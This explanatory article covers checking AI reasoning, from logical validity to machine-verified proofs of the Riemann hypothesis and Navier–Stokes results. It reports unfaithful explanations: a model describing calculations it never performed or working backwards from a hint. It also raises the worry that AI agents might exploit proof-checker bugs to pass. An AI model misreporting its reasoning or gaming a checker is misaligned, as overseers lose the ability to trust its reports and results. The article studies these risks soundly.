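# Checking whether an AI system's conclusions follow from its premises

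## When a conclusion follows from its premises

Checking whether an AI system's conclusions follow from its premises means deciding whether the reasons the system gave for an answer support that answer. The reasons may form a mathematical proof, an application of a company's written rules, a set of probabilities or a research report, and each has a different standard for good support. Logicians and philosophers developed most of the vocabulary long before there was any machine reasoning to check, and an example from a pharmacy is enough to introduce it.

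> A patient takes drug A. Nobody on drug A may take drug B. So she may not take drug B.

The first two sentences are the premises, the statements taken as given. The third is the conclusion, and the step from premises to conclusion is an inference. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The pharmacy argument is valid, but whether it is sound depends on facts outside the three sentences, such as whether she stopped taking drug A last week.

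Most logicians hold that validity depends on form alone, so the inference still holds if one replaces the patient and the drugs with anything else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives a valid argument with absurd premises: every toaster is made of gold, anything made of gold can travel through time, and so every toaster can travel through time. The same article gives an invalid argument whose premises and conclusion are all true: every pope lives at the Vatican, John Paul II lives there, and so he is a pope. It is invalid because a gardener who lived at the Vatican would also fit the premises without being a pope. Showing that an argument is invalid therefore doesn't show that its conclusion is false. The patient may have to avoid drug B because of an allergy, even if the argument from drug A fails.

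(Mathematical logicians use both words in a second way. They call a single formula valid if it comes out true under every interpretation, and a whole system of rules sound if it proves only valid formulas. Papers on checking programs often borrow this and call a checker sound if it never accepts an invalid argument.)

People tend to judge a syllogism valid when they find its conclusion believable, even if the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, and language models do the same. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested whether models could judge the validity of 1,280 syllogisms regardless of whether their conclusions were true. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B correctly judged every valid argument with a true conclusion but only about 61% of the valid arguments with a false one. It also accepted roughly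 a third of the invalid arguments with true conclusions. When it reasoned step by step first, its accuracy on valid arguments with false conclusions rose to 93%. A newer model, Qwen3-14B, showed almost no bias when it also reasoned step by step.

These models are small by 2026 standards, and the strongest systems probably have much less trouble with a three-line syllogism. Still, SemEval, a series of shared tests for language systems, devoted one of its 2026 tasks to the problem. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), the organisers divide a system's accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE measures how much its verdicts depend on plausibility, so a system with no such bias keeps its full accuracy. The bias is a particular problem in a model that grades other models' arguments, because it leads to errors on bad arguments for conclusions that look right, and those are the bad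 arguments a reader would be least likely to catch unaided.

### Support that new information can overturn

Suppose the second premise were instead that *few people* on drug A may take drug B. The premises would still support the conclusion, and a pharmacist who knew nothing else would be right to withhold drug B. But if she learned that the few exceptions are patients with healthy kidneys, and that this patient's kidneys are healthy, the premises would no longer support the conclusion, even though both would still be true. In the original version, with "nobody", new information might show that a premise is false, but it can't make the conclusion false while both premises are true.

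The two kinds of support are usually called deductive and inductive. Stanford University's teaching page *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* defines a deductive argument as one whose premises are claimed to guarantee its conclusion, and an inductive argument as one whose premises are claimed to provide some grounds for it. Philosophers disagree about how to draw this distinction and whether a clean one exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* considers dropping the two categories and looking only at the standards used to evaluate an argument. That approach suits a checker rather well, because the argument with "few" fails the deductive standard but meets a reasonable inductive one, and anyone who acts on it ought to know both facts.

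Deductive and inductive support also differ in how they hold up over many steps. A chain of valid steps is itself valid, so a deduction of any length can be checked one step at a time. Inductive support weakens as uncertain steps accumulate. If each of a hundred independent claims has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%. The preface paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* traces to a 1965 paper by Makinson, involves a similar problem. An author has carefully researched every claim in her book and has good reason to believe each one, yet she also has excellent reason to believe that the book contains a mistake. Likewise, a reviewer may find every paragraph of a long research report convincing and still have excellent reason to believe that the report contains a mistake.

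### A standard for the output

Deductive validity and inductive strength are normative, meaning that they are standards for judging an output regardless of what produced it. The pharmacy argument is equally valid whether a pharmacist or a language model wrote it. Kant thought that logic teaches how we ought to think rather than how we do think, and Frege classed logic with ethics as a normative science. Probability theory and rules of evidence provide such standards for forecasts and for claims about the world, respectively. For example, one can test a set of forecast probabilities for coherence, which means that they are consistent with one another.

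A descriptive account explains how the model computed what it wrote, which is a different question from whether its conclusion follows from its premises. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced some of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises what they found when the model added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. That explanation is correct arithmetic (6 and 9 make 15, so you write 5 and carry 1), but it is wrong about what happened inside the network.

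The gap was more worrying on harder math problems. When asked for the cosine of a large number, the model's output sometimes described running a calculation that the researchers could find no sign of. When they supplied a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it. Anthropic warns that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so the researchers may have missed a calculation that did take place.

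Bertolazzi and colleagues measured how accurately models judge validity, then looked for an explanation of the errors in the same models' internal activations. The accuracy figures are normative because they compare the models' verdicts with the correct ones. In the activations, the direction separating "valid" from "invalid" verdicts lay close to the direction separating "true" from "false" (an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 would mean the same direction). Adding the truth direction to the activations could flip a model's verdict on validity. This partly explains the errors, but identifying them as errors first required the normative standard.

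The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that such a standard has less authority over a reasoner than people assume, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his challenge at length. Logic concerns relations between statements, while reasoning involves forming and revising beliefs, so in his view the first does not translate directly into advice about the second. Suppose a pharmacist believes both premises of the original argument and then learns that a specialist has properly cleared this patient to take both drugs. She should give up the premise about "nobody" rather than conclude that the patient may not take drug B. Nor should anyone try to derive every consequence of what they believe, since there are infinitely many and nearly all are useless.

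These are good objections to logic as a guide for thinking, but they have much less force against a later check of whether the conclusion, as written, follows from the premises, as written. The encyclopedia also describes a rival tradition that bases the authority of logic on public practices such as assertion, in which someone who asserts something has to stand by its consequences or retract it. This tradition seems to better fit an AI system's written answer and the people who publish or rely on it. It also explains why a passed check is useful when the conclusion is unbelievable, since the reader then has reason to re-examine the premises.

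### Checking a proof and finding one

To hand the pharmacy argument to a program, someone first has to write it in a formal language, and this already involves choices. Ordinary sentences can hide their form. "The King and Queen are visiting dignitaries", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, may describe who they are or what they are doing, and an inference that is valid on one reading fails on the other. In the pharmacy, someone has to decide whether "takes drug A" covers a patient who swallowed her last dose yesterday. With that settled, write A(x) for "x takes drug A", B(x) for "x may take drug B" and p for the patient. A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is a premise or follows from earlier lines by a stated rule:

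1. For every x, if A(x) then not B(x). (Premise.)
2. A(p). (Premise.)
3. If A(p) then not B(p). (From line 1, putting p for x.)
4. Not B(p). (From lines 2 and 3 by modus ponens, the rule that allows one to infer Q from "if P then Q" and P.)

A program can check whether a line of a proof follows from earlier lines by comparing their forms. For example, if the new line is Q, the program looks for one earlier line of the form "if P then Q" and another that is exactly P. The check doesn't depend on what P and Q mean. A million-line proof takes longer to check, but the program still finishes and reports whether each step follows. Proof assistants such as Lean rely on this.

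Without line 3 and the reasons for line 4, only the premises and the proposed conclusion remain, and deciding whether the conclusion follows is much harder. David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed this problem in 1928 for first-order logic, which can express "every x", "some x" and relations between individuals. The problem, which became known as the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, was to find a mechanical method that settles the question for any formula. *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem* (Church, 1936) and *On Computable Numbers* (Turing, 1936) proved that no such method exists.

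Turing showed how to write, for any computing machine, a formula that is provable exactly when that machine ever prints a 0. A general method for deciding provability would therefore decide, for every machine, whether it ever prints a 0. Earlier in the paper, he had shown that no machine can do this. Church had already proved that the decision problem has no solution for certain systems containing some arithmetic, and he showed that a method for plain first-order logic would yield a method for one of those systems.

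Turing notes that one can build a machine that proves all the provable formulas one after another. This machine will eventually prove any conclusion that follows from its premises. Until a proof appears, however, an observer can't tell whether it is still to come or doesn't exist, so a failed search leaves open whether the conclusion follows.

Turing later wrote to his mentor Max Newman that he saw no essential difference between a proof-checking machine and a proof-finding one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* recounts. This makes sense in principle, because running a checker on every possible text in order of length will eventually find any proof that exists. But there is no general way to tell in advance how long the search will take.

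Many narrower problems do have decision methods. One such method covers arguments whose predicates each apply to one thing at a time, such as the pharmacy argument. There are four kinds of person in that argument, because a person may or may not be on drug A and may or may not be allowed drug B. The "nobody" premise rules out anyone who is on drug A and allowed drug B. The patient is on drug A, so she is not allowed drug B. The number of cases is finite, so all of them can be checked. Solvers, programs that decide whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, settle such questions by checking whether the premises can be true while the conclusion is false.

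The difficulty of checking an AI system's answer therefore depends heavily on how much of the reasoning comes with it. A checker given a full formal proof only has to verify each step, which is easy, but one given only a conclusion has to search for a proof, and that search may never end. Most answers include some steps and omit others, so the checker has to do a small search to fill each gap.

### The rules a check has to trust

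Line 4 of the formal proof depends on modus ponens, which is not one of the lines. Adding it as a line would still leave a rule to trust, as Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* shows. The Tortoise accepts two premises, (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It does not accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still does not accept Z, because Z follows from A, B and C only if it also grants (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles adds D, and the same reasoning then calls for E. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps so far, with several million to come.

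Carroll attached no moral to the story. Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to the dialogue, also titled *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, reports that nobody replied to it in his lifetime, though philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic. Platonic Realms' *Carroll’s Paradox* gives a common reading, that axioms are not enough and one must also specify the rules of inference that lead from them to their consequences. A rule is applied to premises, so each time Achilles turns the rule into another premise, somebody still has to draw the conclusion from it.

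An argument is valid only by some set of rules, so a person who relies on a verdict of validity also relies on the rules behind it. A checking program's rules are in its code, and no text it reads can replace them. A second program could check the first, but it would have rules of its own. Even careful checkers can reach different verdicts if they use different rules. For example, Bertolazzi and colleagues count this syllogism as valid: "All canines are cats, all canines are dogs, therefore some dogs are cats." It is valid in traditional Aristotelian logic, which assumes that there are some canines. In modern first-order logic, "all canines are cats" is true if there are no canines, so the argument needs an extra premise that at least one exists. Similarly, classical logic allows the step from "not not P" to P, but intuitionistic logic, a stricter system that some mathematicians prefer, does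 not.

### Four questions

Suppose a language model tells a pharmacist that the patient may not take drug B, and gives the two premises as its reasons. We need to check four things about that answer, and a method that settles one may not settle the other three.

1. **Does each step follow?** Here it does, and a program can confirm it.
2. **Does the checked text match what the author meant?** If the drug's leaflet has "few people" and the formal version has "for every x", the program will approve an argument that the leaflet does not support.
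3. **Are the premises true?** No amount of logic will reveal whether she takes drug A. The pharmacist has to look at her records, or ask her.
4. **Did this reasoning produce the answer?** The model may have matched two drug names that often occur together in warnings and composed the argument afterwards. If the argument is sound, this makes no difference to what the patient should do today. It does make a difference to how far the pharmacist can trust the model's next answer, about a drug for which no familiar warning exists.

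## The Riemann hypothesis in Lean: a complete machine check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note and an archive of code on his website. He wrote that he believed he had discovered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude, the company's model. The hypothesis was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He published no written proof. The archive holds a formal proof in the language of the proof assistant Lean, with about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Its only direct dependency is Mathlib, Lean's shared library of formal mathematics. The next day the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the proof as correct in the two communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

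Nobody has read the whole proof. Those who accept it rely on the output of a few programs, so what those programs did matters a good deal.

### The hypothesis

The zeta function starts from an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Here s is a complex number, so its real and imaginary parts give a point in a plane. The sum approaches a fixed value only when the real part of s is above 1, but there is exactly one natural way to extend the function to every other point except s = 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the other zeros lie on the vertical line where the real part is 1/2. The zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers up to a given size differs from a smooth estimate. If the other zeros all lie on that line, the primes are spread about as evenly as they could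 be.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic mathematician claims to have solved 167-year-old math problem with Claude* quotes the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, as saying that the first ten trillion zeros are all on the line. This is inductive support for the hypothesis, but a single zero off the line would disprove it, and a proof would rule out any such zero.

### How Lean checks a proof

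The pharmacy argument looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem no_drug_B (Person : Type) (A B : Person → Prop) (p : Person)
    (rule : ∀ x, A x → ¬ B x) (takesA : A p) : ¬ B p :=
  rule p takesA
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement, and `rule p takesA` is the proof. Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 3 has the type "natural number", and supplying text where a function needs a number causes an error. Lean also treats statements, such as `¬ B p` ("not B of p"), as types. A proof of a statement is any expression, or term, that has that type, so Lean checks a proof by checking that the term has the claimed type.

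In the example, `rule` is a proof that for every x, if x takes drug A then x may not take drug B. Lean treats a proof of a "for every" statement as a function, so `rule` takes a person and returns a proof about that person. `rule p` therefore has the type `A p → ¬ B p`, which was line 3 of the formal proof in the previous section. A proof of "if P then Q" is also a function, which takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q. Applying `rule p` to `takesA` gives a term of type `¬ B p`, which was line 4 and is what the theorem claims. Lean would reject `rule takesA`, because `rule` takes a person as its first argument and `takesA` is a proof. In Lean, modus ponens is the rule for applying a function. It is part of the checking program rather than another premise, as Carroll's Tortoise showed it has to be.

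Lean's kernel does this type-checking. Most users never write terms like `rule p takesA` by hand. They call tactics, which are programs that search for a suitable term, and another program, the elaborator, fills in details the user left out. A tactic may be badly written and may use any search method, because the kernel checks the term it produces. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a university course text, describes this division of labour as "the tactic engine proposes; the kernel disposes." Likewise, the kernel should reject a wrong proof from Claude, and it makes no difference how Claude found a correct one.

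The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn designed one of the first systems of this kind, Automath, in the late 1960s. A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it produces complete proofs that a small, independent program can check. Anyone who doubts the kernel can then write another one. In slides from a talk, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, tells users that they can export their proofs to external checkers or implement their own (de Moura, 2025).

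### The checks, in order

Eight days before Alpöge's release, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog for mathematicians learning Lean, listed four questions to ask of any AI-written Lean code before believing it. The joint statement answers them one by one. The most detailed record is *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), by the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland. It lists each check with its result and the files needed to repeat it, as of 22:05 UTC on the day of the release.

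The first check is compilation. Lean reads each file, builds the terms and passes them to the kernel. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, which rules out the ordinary mistakes of a long proof, such as a step that doesn't follow or a lemma slightly weaker than the one a later file needs. Compiling a large proof can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the code until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

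Compiling a Lean file also runs any programs the author put in it, including ones that act on Lean itself. Xena recommends a sandbox because nobody knows in advance what AI-generated code will do. In principle, such a program could write a "theorem" into the compiled files that the kernel never checked. A kernel replay rules this out. Developers on the Lean community (2023) forum described a small program that loads the compiled files and rechecks every definition and theorem with the kernel, without running any of the author's programs. Sutherland did this for every file, and the kernel rejected nothing. He also compared more than 8,000 compiled Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies and found no changes to the library the proof uses.

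A theorem can pass both checks and still rest on an assumption. Lean lets a user declare any statement as an axiom, including the Riemann hypothesis itself, and the keyword `sorry` fills any gap in a proof at the cost of a warning. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or through its lemmas. For Alpöge's main theorems the list has three entries, all standard in Lean:

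- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: objects that one has chosen to identify become equal, as 1/2 and 2/4 do when they become one fraction.
- `Classical.choice`: given a proof that a collection isn't empty, one may take a member of it.

Lean uses these three axioms to derive the step from "not not P" to P. An intuitionist would therefore object to the proof, as they would to much of modern mathematics, but nearly everyone else accepts the axioms.

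### Is it the right theorem?

A correct proof is no use if it proves the wrong statement, and errors in a formal statement can be easy to miss. Buzzard gives a two-line example of a false statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b and c, and every n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles because it is well-formed.

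Mathlib has contained a definition called `RiemannHypothesis` since before Alpöge's release. It is the statement that, for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The formula uses n + 1 because n can be 0, so the excluded points are −2, −4, −6 and so on. The definition also excludes s = 1 because functions in Mathlib have a value everywhere, even where mathematicians would leave them undefined.

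The 17 million lines of AI-written code could somewhere redefine `RiemannHypothesis`, or a notion it depends on, as something easier to prove. To rule this out, community members wrote the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, with `sorry` in place of a proof. Two independently written tools, `comparator` and a mode of the checker con-leche, compared that statement with the one Alpöge's code proves, and both found that they match. The comparison also covered four other theorems, including the same claim for all Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. This claim is often called the generalised Riemann hypothesis, though the theorem doesn't cover broader families of L-functions.

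The definition still has to be the right one, and no program can confirm that. The Riemann hypothesis is an unusually favourable case because its definition is short, and number theorists and Lean experts vetted it before anyone presented them with a proof. Mathlib also contains theorems about its zeta function, such as ζ(2) = π²/6, which would be very hard to prove if the function were defined wrongly. Buzzard contrasts this with the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently announced that it had formalised. The statement of that theorem alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He writes that the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it.

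### Second opinions

Every check so far except con-leche's comparison involves Lean's own kernel. For the remaining checks, a program called `lean4export` writes the whole proof to a single data file of about 62 billion bytes. The file contains terms and types but no code for a checker to run, so a malicious program hidden in the source files can't interfere with the checking. The joint statement reports that dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same file. Enter.co, a Colombian technology site, adds that one rebuild, on a machine with no network connection, matched the original byte for byte. A memory or software fault on one computer would almost certainly have produced a different file.

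Several checkers then examined the proof, most of them working from this file. The joint statement describes only con-leche and con-ron as coming with proofs of their own correctness. Mint (2026) reported this correctly, but Enter.co named nanoda instead of con-ron. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the status of each checker in more detail.

| Checker | Language | Result on the Riemann proof | Proof of its own correctness |
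|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | Accepted every compiled file | No |
| nanoda | Rust | Accepted the exported proof, in about 28 minutes | No |
| lean4lean | Lean | Accepted every compiled file | Unfinished in October 2026 |
| con-leche | Lean | Accepted the exported proof, in just over 3 minutes | Yes |
| con-ron | Rust | Older version declined it; listed in the joint statement the next day | Yes, by way of con-leche |

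When Sutherland ran the version of con-ron that came with Lean, it stopped without a verdict because it didn't support one kind of definition in the proof, not because it found an error. The older con-leche stopped at the same place, but the current version did not. Five files exceeded lean4lean's default step limit because they require long kernel computations. They passed once he raised the limit.

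The joint statement lists the official kernel among the programs that checked the exported file, but Sutherland's runs of the kernel on that file were unfinished on 20 November, and Enter.co reported two days later that they were still going. The joint statement may refer to someone else's runs. The discrepancy matters little, since the official kernel had already accepted every file in the replay.

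### The false disproof of Collatz

An incident in the summer of 2026 raised the question of whether a second proof checker is worth using. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an incorrect Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. According to the conjecture, you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's official kernel accepted the proof, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, a second checker.

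de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what happened. Lean users can define new types, and one definition may nest inside another. The kernel translates such a nested definition into a simpler one, and in this translation some parameters disappeared before the kernel had checked them. By putting an ill-typed expression in one of those places, one could get the kernel to accept a proof of `False`, the statement that has no proof, and from `False` everything follows. The developers published a fix one hour after receiving a report. Nanoda did check the missing spot, but it had an unrelated bug of its own, which its maintainers had fixed the week before. The expression that the official kernel never inspected happened to be one that the old nanoda wrongly let through. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had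 seen the report about nanoda.

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared storing complete proofs for rechecking to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either when the first breaks down. He thinks the underlying problem is that Lean builds too much into its kernel. Systems such as HOL Light start from a few primitive rules and derive things like recursive definitions from them, so a mistake in the derivation can't produce a false theorem.

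Paulson is surely right that a smaller kernel leaves fewer places for bugs, but his point about independent checkers now looks weaker. Two days after he made it, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, had found several more mistakes in the official kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Selsam was deliberately searching for mistakes, so these don't quite meet Paulson's challenge, which was about errors in actual use. But they do show that nanoda would have stopped those errors, that the Collatz proof needed two different bugs at once, and that the official kernel had more bugs than its users knew. Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) had warned that testing is poor at finding this kind of bug, since it tends to arise where the developer never thought to look.

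### Proving a checker correct

Joachim Breitner, a developer at the non-profit Lean Focused Research Organization, started work on con-leche that summer. As Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls, people had begun to worry that AI agents might find it easier to exploit a bug in the kernel than to prove the theorem they had been given. He had not seen any agent do this unless someone asked it to. Still, AI systems were finding bugs quickly, and he concluded that the real remedy was a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. (This is "soundness" in the second sense, the one that applies to programs.)

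The proof interprets Lean in set theory. Each type corresponds to a set, and each term of that type to a member of the set. The type `False` corresponds to the empty set. Con-leche's correctness theorem guarantees that everything con-leche accepts has such an interpretation. Con-leche therefore cannot accept a proof of `False`, because that proof would correspond to a member of the empty set, which has no members.

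This covers both mistakes in con-leche's code and flaws in Lean's logic, but it rests on assumptions, and de Moura lists the main ones. One is that the set theory is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Most mathematicians already rely on a set theory of this general kind when they accept written proofs, so the assumption adds little. The correctness proof is also a Lean proof that the official kernel checked, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. For the Riemann proof to be wrong as well, con-leche would also have to contain a fault that the Riemann proof triggers, and nanoda would have to miss the same error.

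Finally, the theorem is about con-leche's source code, but the program that runs is built by Lean's compiler and relies on Lean's runtime (the supporting code for things like arithmetic on large numbers), either of which could have bugs. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and then used a verification tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. Rust's compiler is unlikely to share a bug with Lean's.

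A runtime bug has already made Lean seem to approve a nonsensical few-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as shown in a screenshot that Marc Ilunga, of the security company Trail of Bits, published in September. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) traces the bug to the runtime function that cuts pieces out of strings, and stresses that the kernel's rules were not at fault. The bug affects every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. The two checkers that accepted the exported file, nanoda and con-leche, still offer good protection against this bug, because nanoda is written in Rust and Sutherland gives instructions for building con-leche with Lean 4.36.0, which came after the fix.

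Claude's involvement at so many points is a little uncomfortable. It found much of the Riemann proof, and it wrote con-leche and con-leche's correctness proof under Breitner's supervision. Sutherland also ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This would be a serious problem if the case for the theorem rested on Claude's reports, but Sutherland published the files and their digital fingerprints, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks without Claude. Techno-Science reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has replicated them and found no errors. The official kernel and nanoda also predate the Riemann proof, and neither depends on con-leche.

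### A proof too long to survey

Philosophers had this argument once before, about the theorem that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer to work through more than a thousand configurations, far too many to check by hand. In a 1979 paper, *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof in the traditional sense has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can look it over and verify it. Nobody could do that for the computer's part, so belief in the theorem rested partly on the reliability of a machine, which is an empirical matter, much like belief in the result of an experiment.

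Tymoczko thought that accepting the four-colour theorem meant changing the concept of proof, though he did not reject the theorem. He imagined a community of Martian mathematicians who come to accept the results of a genius named Simon on nothing more than "Simon says". He argued that an appeal to a computer has the same form, although we have better evidence that computers are reliable.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused whether something is a proof with whether we can check that it is one. On this view, an unsurveyable proof is still a proof in the old sense, and a computer is a new way of checking it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in the same year that the empirical element was not new, because mathematicians had always depended on the reliability of whoever did the calculations. Georges Gonthier gave a more practical reply. By 2005 he had written a formal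 proof of the whole four-colour theorem in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. After that, people could trust a general checker that many others used for other theorems, instead of the special-purpose programs that had worked through the configurations.

Gonthier's reply applies well to the Riemann proof. Claude is much closer to Simon than Appel and Haken's computer was, and "Claude says" would be a terrible reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis. The reason to believe it is instead that several programs, written by different teams and short enough for people to study, each accepted the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* responds to the complaint that it is circular to have one computer check another's work. It answers that the two are very different kinds of program, because a language model is statistical while a proof checker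 follows exact rules.

Tymoczko would still be right that confidence in the theorem is partly empirical. Dozens of people rebuild a file on different machines and compare the results, as scientists do with an experiment. But confidence in a long written proof is also partly empirical, because it depends on whether the referees were paying attention, and the risk of a missed error grows with every page. A kernel is as reliable in the last million lines as in the first, so for a proof of this length, a machine check is probably much more reliable than any human reading could be.

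A machine check doesn't show why the theorem is true. Mathematicians who survey a proof usually come away with ideas they can use elsewhere, but so far nobody has done that here. Alpöge says he steered the work towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. A machine-generated draft in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he concedes in a footnote that he isn't yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense". Lean checked the code but not the note, so the description could be wrong even though the theorem is right.

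### How mathematicians have responded

Enter.co reports that Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and said that no human understands it yet. This seems a fair summary of the evidence. Before the certification, Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile told Scientific American that a proof that is both correct and understood would be "something like a Rosetta Stone" linking different branches of mathematics, according to IBTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

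Number theorists have proved many results on the condition that the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. The results that need only the version for Dirichlet L-functions now hold without that condition, whether or not anyone can follow the proof.

A group called the Association for Human Mathematics published a protest against presenting work of this kind as progress in mathematics, and other researchers dismissed the protest as an attempt to protect the profession. Rubinstein has already released a draft explaining some of the mathematics in the proof. Alpöge intends to learn the argument and write it up properly, and he expects it to become much simpler.

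The Clay Mathematics Institute's website still listed the problem as "Unsolved" on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require that a solution appear in a qualifying publication, that at least two years then pass, and that mathematicians around the world accept the result. Even if a journal had published a written version at once, the institute could not have considered awarding the prize before late 2028.

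## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper: a checked theorem and an unchecked argument

Alpöge released only a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Ten weeks earlier, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI had released both a formal proof and a written one for the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. Lean accepted the formal proof, but that doesn't establish that the paper is correct, because the paper's intermediate results and arguments differ in places from the ones Lean checked.

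The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity and pressure of a fluid change over time. The prize problem asks, roughly, whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. OpenAI's paper, *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, argues that it need not, by constructing a flow that breaks down after a finite time. The company described the accompanying code as "Lean 4 formalizations of the results presented in" this paper and a second one on the Euler equations, which govern fluids without viscosity. The next day, Computational Complexity's blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) remarked that mathematicians had started using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems with Alpöge, held back one result because its Lean check had not finished. A comment under the post suggested that any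 mistake was more likely to be in the Lean statement of the problem than in Lean itself.

Four weeks later, on 6 October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) reported a problem elsewhere. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* says that parts of OpenAI's paper do not match the Lean code. It takes no position on whether the written proof is correct, but says the Lean proof gives no assurance that it is. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. These positions are compatible. If OpenAI is right, Lean has checked one proof of the theorem, and the different proof written in the paper still needs referees.

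### Two tasks with one name

Autoformalisation, translation by an AI system from ordinary language into a formal language, can refer to two different tasks. Suppose someone has a written proof of a theorem and has already stated the theorem correctly in Lean. One task is to produce a Lean proof of that statement, and the system succeeds if Lean accepts the result without `sorry` or extra axioms. The other is to translate the written proof itself, so that every definition, lemma and step means the same in Lean as in the original. A Lean proof of the statement shows that the theorem is true, but checking whether the written argument is correct requires translating it.

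Bastounis and colleagues illustrate the gap with a piece of school algebra:

> Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. Then p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

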